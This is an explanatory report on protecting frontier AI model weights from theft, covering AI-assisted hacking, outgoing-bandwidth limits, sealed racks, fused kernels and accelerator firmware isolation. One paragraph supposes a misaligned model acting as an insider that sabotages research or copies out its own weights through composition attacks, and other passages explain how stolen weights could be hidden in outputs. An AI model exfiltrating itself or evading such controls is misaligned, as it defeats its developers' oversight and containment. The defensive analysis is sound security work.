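So far the comparison has treated OC5 as fixed. AI also helps attackers, so a chip may have to resist stronger attacks in 2031 than RAND had in mind in 2024.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and called this a new milestone. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the same kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's figures are self-reported and come from a model built for the task, so the two cases don't measure a trend. They still suggest that finding flaws in widely used software has become much easier.

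AI could blur the line between RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories. If it made each specialist ten times as productive, an OC4 team could do as much skilled work as an unaided OC5 team, which is ten times larger. The OC4 team would still lack some of the access and equipment that a state reserves for its top priorities. But the leading states run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so attacks close to OC5 in technical effort could become routine. An AI developer would then need SL5-level software and hardware defences even if no government had made it a top-priority target.

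AI probably helps less with physical attacks on an accelerator than with other kinds. It can search drivers, firmware and communication protocols for flaws, or help an intruder reach the manufacturer's signing key. Opening a package and placing a probe on a circuit still takes laboratory equipment and physical access, although AI could help interpret the signals. The accelerator's dependence on the host CPU may therefore become dangerous sooner than its lack of tamper sensors. That would be a reason to ship accelerator-controlled isolation first, even if the full list of protections has to wait.

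Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix, and CNA reports that OpenAI sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A chip manufacturer could search its own firmware this way before release. But a mistake in the root of trust's circuits stays in every chip, while the tools for finding it continue to improve.

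If the risk of a successful attack stays constant, a chip with an 80% chance of protecting the model weights for two years has a 57% chance of protecting them for five. If the rate of successful attacks instead grows by half every year, the chance falls to about 76% over two years and 23% over five. The growth rate is an assumption, but a chip could meet SL5 when it ships and fall below it well before its owner would normally retire it. A manufacturer that starts in 2027 should therefore design for the attackers of the mid-2030s, which may require more sensors and redundancy than the current draft implies.

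The attacker could eventually be the protected model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a new kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy out its own weights. Version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures aimed specifically at this threat, though many of the defences against states also help. Such a model would start inside the weight enclave, past the guards and the isolated network. If it also wrote much of the company's research code, it would have many chances to combine approved programs into a composition attack, and accelerators have no proven defence against those attacks. Thiergart does not think any design could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but she believes strong containment could give people time to find a better solution.

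## What can protect weights before such accelerators exist

A developer that keeps its most dangerous model in one building could come close to SL5 before any SL5-capable accelerator ships. A slow outgoing connection, guards and sealed racks can provide much of the protection that the draft standard assigns to the chip. These measures work poorly for a model that runs on rented machines in many places, so a model deployed that way can't reach SL5 until SL5-capable accelerators are available.

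The answer also depends on the definition of SL5. No facility can fully meet the draft standard until a chip with the required features ships. RAND's looser definition allows other measures, and the hardware it calls for at critical points could be a simple device on a network cable.

### A limit on outgoing data

A weight enclave connects only to the developer's isolated SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware on that connection that limits how many bits can leave each second. The limit holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the enclave undetected. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) compares a cable's bandwidth to the strength of a robot that can lift only 5 kilograms, since neither limit depends on what the software does.

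If the weights take up S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, copying them out takes 8S/B seconds. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit per second the copy takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to 500 gigabytes and makes the model somewhat less accurate, which a thief may accept. A thief who already has an earlier version of the model might need to send only the changes. The developer should therefore set the limit for the smallest copy that would still be useful, which may be much smaller than the file on its own disks.

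| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 63 kilobits per second | 8 years | 2 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

The model's outputs have to leave through the same connection. If a token takes about 4 bytes, a limit of 63 kilobits per second allows roughly 2,000 tokens per second. A company that runs 1,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second, produces 50,000 tokens per second and needs 1.6 megabits per second to export them all. At that speed, an attacker could send out the compressed weights in 29 days.

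Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can delete the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside then carry out. If 95% of the tokens in the example are intermediate reasoning and stay inside, an outgoing rate of 80 kilobits per second is enough, and stealing the compressed weights at that rate would take about 19 months. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can also move into the enclave.

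The safe assumption is that an attacker can use the whole connection to steal the weights, because one who controls the machines inside the enclave can delay the real outputs or hide pieces of the weights in them. Monitoring could, to some extent, limit the attacker to the capacity that real outputs leave free. If it held the attacker to a tenth of a 1-megabit connection, stealing the compressed copy would take 460 days instead of 46. Running the same model in several enclaves makes theft faster, because an attacker who has compromised five of them can take a fifth of the weights from each.

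The limit makes up for much of what current accelerators lack. If a compromised host reads the weights from an accelerator's memory, or extracts them with a composition attack, it still has to send them through the slow connection. The attacker then has to get them out of the wider SL5 network, which is also isolated.

The bandwidth limit protects small secrets much less. If an attacker secretly copies an encrypted drive while a courier carries it between enclaves, they need only the decryption key to read it. A typical key has 256 bits and crosses a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, so keys need separate protection, such as a hardware security module. A written description of a new training method might take up 100 kilobytes and could leave in less than a second. The limit also does nothing against sabotage, since it restricts data leaving the enclave,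 and harmful data or code comes in.

The device needs no new science, because slow connections are easy to build. Preparing the building takes longer, as does moving research into an environment where nobody can copy out a large file. Anthropic's prototype research environment is an early step toward this. An enclave with a data limit could therefore be working well before 2031 if a developer committed to one soon.

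### Guards, shielding and sealed racks

The data limit can't stop someone who carries the weights out on a drive or attaches a probe with its own transmitter, so the facility has to prevent these attacks. The draft standard's two-person rule, shielded racks and ban on wireless devices partly replace tamper sensors on the chip, because an intruder in a guarded room would rarely have the equipment and time to open the chip's package and probe its circuits.

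An attacker could intercept a failed accelerator on its way back to the manufacturer for repair. The accelerator's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but its identity key stays in the chip, and the attacker could extract it. The developer can prevent this by removing the chip's identity from its list of approved devices and destroying the hardware on site.

Sealed enclosures around existing hardware could add protection without a new chip. In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) examine how to build such enclosures. The guarantees are mainly meant to let developers prove how they have used their accelerators, for example under an international treaty. The design therefore adds a processor that checks the accelerator's work, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering.

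A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the attack as it happens and immediately erases the keys or disables the accelerator. The latter needs a battery so that an attacker cannot switch off the sensors by cutting the power. An enclosure can also derive its secret key from the physical properties of its wall, so that damaging the wall destroys the key.

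Evidence of tampering may be enough for a treaty, because a country that breaks the seals on thousands of machines would get caught. But it may come too late to protect secret weights, since the thief already has the copy when the owner finds the broken seal. Tamper-evident seals are more useful inside an enclave that limits outgoing data. If staff inspect every seal once a week and sending out the compressed weights takes 46 days, the developer has time to find a probe and shut down the connection. This works only if guards also stop anyone from carrying the recorded data out.

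Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to an entire data centre. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to attack, but it must fit one particular accelerator and let its heat escape. A rack-sized enclosure can follow a standard rack's dimensions. Coolant pipes can pass through its wall, or an internal loop can transfer heat to a second loop outside. Data moving between accelerators in the same rack stays inside the enclosure, so an outsider cannot probe it even if it is unencrypted. Data that leaves the rack still needs encryption, which a modified network card could provide.

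The main drawback of a large enclosure is that something inside will fail. In the research cluster that Zeoli cites, H100s were replaced at a rate of 0.82% a year. If accelerators in a sealed rack of 72 failed at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.9918^72, or about 45%, and about three would fail over five years. A few spare accelerators would cover those failures, but pumps, cables and power supplies fail too. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in racks like Nvidia's, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

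Their development times are encouraging. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that operators could deploy the result in one to three years. If a project began in January 2027, enclosures could be in use between 2028 and 2030. They estimate two to four years for the full system, including the processor that checks the accelerator's work, if it proves easy to add to existing hardware. Building it into new accelerators and waiting for those to replace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

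These rough estimates assume a funded project, and the shortest covers only the tamper-evident version. Petrie and Aarne write that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated and that researchers broke an older tamper-responsive IBM device. A sealed rack would therefore slow an OC5 attacker and make detection more likely, but it does not reach SL5 by itself.

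### Software that asks less of the manufacturer

Guards and enclosures do not stop a compromised host computer from attempting a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences, and a developer could write the software for one of them without the manufacturer's help.

That defence uses fused kernels, programs that join many steps of a calculation and return only the final result. For a language model, a single program could take in text, pass it through every layer and return the next token. The host could no longer request one multiplication and read a column of the weight table from the answer.

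The developer would have to verify that no kernel leaks weights, either alone or in combination with the others. This is most practical for a finished model that runs the same calculation for years. Researchers often change a model's structure, and each change could require a new kernel and new checks. Training is harder because the weights change constantly and the program has to save them regularly, although it could encrypt them first. Even a perfect fused kernel would not stop attackers from trying to copy the model through its answers, which Nevo lists among the threats to AI systems.

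Fused kernels also depend on protections that current accelerators provide only with the CPU's help. If an attacker who controls the host can load a different program or read the accelerator's memory directly, the verified kernel doesn't protect the weights. The developer doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to solve composition attacks, but still needs isolation and signature checks from the chip, or an enclave that limits the damage when those protections fail.

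The other defence puts the checks in the accelerator's firmware. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built a version of it for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator for data centres. They treat the entire host as hostile, including its CPU and operating system. A model then runs as follows:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware, and the owners of the model and the data send both in encrypted form.
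2. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it will use.
3. It decrypts the model and the data.
4. Before the model runs, the accelerator checks that nobody has altered its programs or its list of tasks.
5. The accelerator encrypts the results and only then lets the host read them.

The fourth step defends against composition attacks. A hostile host might add a task that copies part of the memory to itself, but the check would reveal the addition.

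The design slowed models very little. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, a model with 125 million weights took 0.91% longer to run and one with 8 billion took 0.028% longer, excluding a one-time set-up. The percentage is probably smaller for the larger model because a fixed delay is spread over more computation. Dhar and colleagues changed the firmware and supporting software but not the chip, and developers could keep using PyTorch, a popular programming tool for AI. They contrast this with an earlier design for a chip from the British company Graphcore, which also needed no trusted host but required extensive hardware changes.

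These results make it more likely that firmware could close the isolation gap on some existing accelerators, but they are weaker evidence for frontier models. The largest model in the test had 13 billion weights, and a single Ascend 910A could not load one with 70 billion. A frontier model runs on many accelerators, so its protection must also cover the links between them. Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels, which matter a great deal against an OC5 attacker.

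Several of the researchers worked at Huawei, which makes the chip. An outside team could not install the same changes on Nvidia's GPUs, which accept only firmware signed by Nvidia. The design therefore doesn't require new chips, but it still requires the manufacturer's cooperation. If the circuits in Nvidia's GPUs can support it, Nvidia could release an update years before the full set of chip protections is available.

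Software could do the work of some missing encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified kernels might do the encryption. They roughly estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory about 11%. A developer who urgently needs protection might accept that loss. But the kernels would need a safe way to receive their keys, and a host that can read the accelerator's memory might find the keys there.

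### Whether chip-level protection is indispensable

Some of this evidence suggests that buildings and isolated networks can provide most of the protection. RAND's proposed facility for finished models relies on them, and Nevo suggests that his pilot facilities could also serve as "emergency" sites for models that turn out, after training, to need protection. The limit on outgoing data supports this view because it still works after many other defences have failed, and a developer can test it by trying to send out more data than it allows.

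Chip-level protection also requires the developer to trust the chip's designers and manufacturers, whose work is much harder to inspect than the developer's own doors and network cables. Gloria Z points out that whoever controls a manufacturer's certifying keys could produce valid attestations for any software, without having the chip. Outsiders cannot inspect most chip designs or the factories that make the chips. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for roots of trust, and some commercial products already use open designs, but Gloria Z still considers hardware much harder to audit than open-source software.

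Nevo also argues that better hardware can protect against insiders who are authorized to be near the machines. Two-person rules fail if both people cooperate with the attacker or if someone threatens both their families. With a tamper-responsive accelerator, those two people would also have to defeat the chip. This benefit is greater when more people enter the protected area. A state has many more people to recruit at a large training site with daily repairs than at an enclave that technicians visit once a month.

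Supply-chain implants are a reason to take both positions seriously, because the better defence depends on where the implant is. A server contains network cards, memory modules and control chips from many suppliers, and an attacker could alter any of them before delivery. If only the accelerator ever decrypts the weights, an implant elsewhere in the server can read only encrypted weights. But an implant inside the accelerator can bypass the chip's protections. The data limit and the shielding are then the better defence, because the implant still has to send what it has read to someone outside.

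The case for chip-level protection is clearest when a model runs in many places. A public service that sends its customers a million tokens per second needs about 32 megabits per second of bandwidth, enough for a thief to copy out the compressed weights in 35 hours. If the service were spread over 50 sites, stealing the weights through any single site would take 72 days, but the developer would have 50 sites to guard. If each site had an independent 1% chance per year of a successful physical theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40%. On rented machines, the developer does not choose the guards, and attestation from a tamper-resistant chip may be its only direct evidence of what happens to the weights.

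| Use of the model | Stronger position | Main risk before secure accelerators ship |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and occasional study in one enclave | Facilities and isolation | Insiders who cooperate |
| Running a finished model in one enclave | Facilities and isolation | Implants, and leaks of decryption keys |
| Training and research in one enclave | Facilities first, with chip-level protection as soon as possible | Many staff, frequent repairs and constantly changing programs |
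| Service from many sites or rented machines | Chip-level protection | Theft at the least secure site |

Training is the hardest case to judge. A single enclave can hold the accelerators and limit outgoing data, so a developer could begin training in one before 2031 with far better protection than it has today. But the defences that suit a finished model, such as running only fixed programs and keeping the racks closed, hinder research. Each exception for a researcher or technician gives an attacker another way in, and a chip that protects the weights from the people around it would make those exceptions less dangerous.

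A pilot enclave could show how large this difference is. The draft standard already includes regular tests in which staff try to get data out. If a skilled team with insiders' credentials repeatedly failed to remove a realistic set of dummy weights, the case for waiting for a better accelerator would weaken, at least for models that stay inside the enclave. The same result would be little evidence that weights are safe on the machines that run a public service. Until secure accelerators ship, the developer's only reliable option there is to keep its most dangerous model off those machines.
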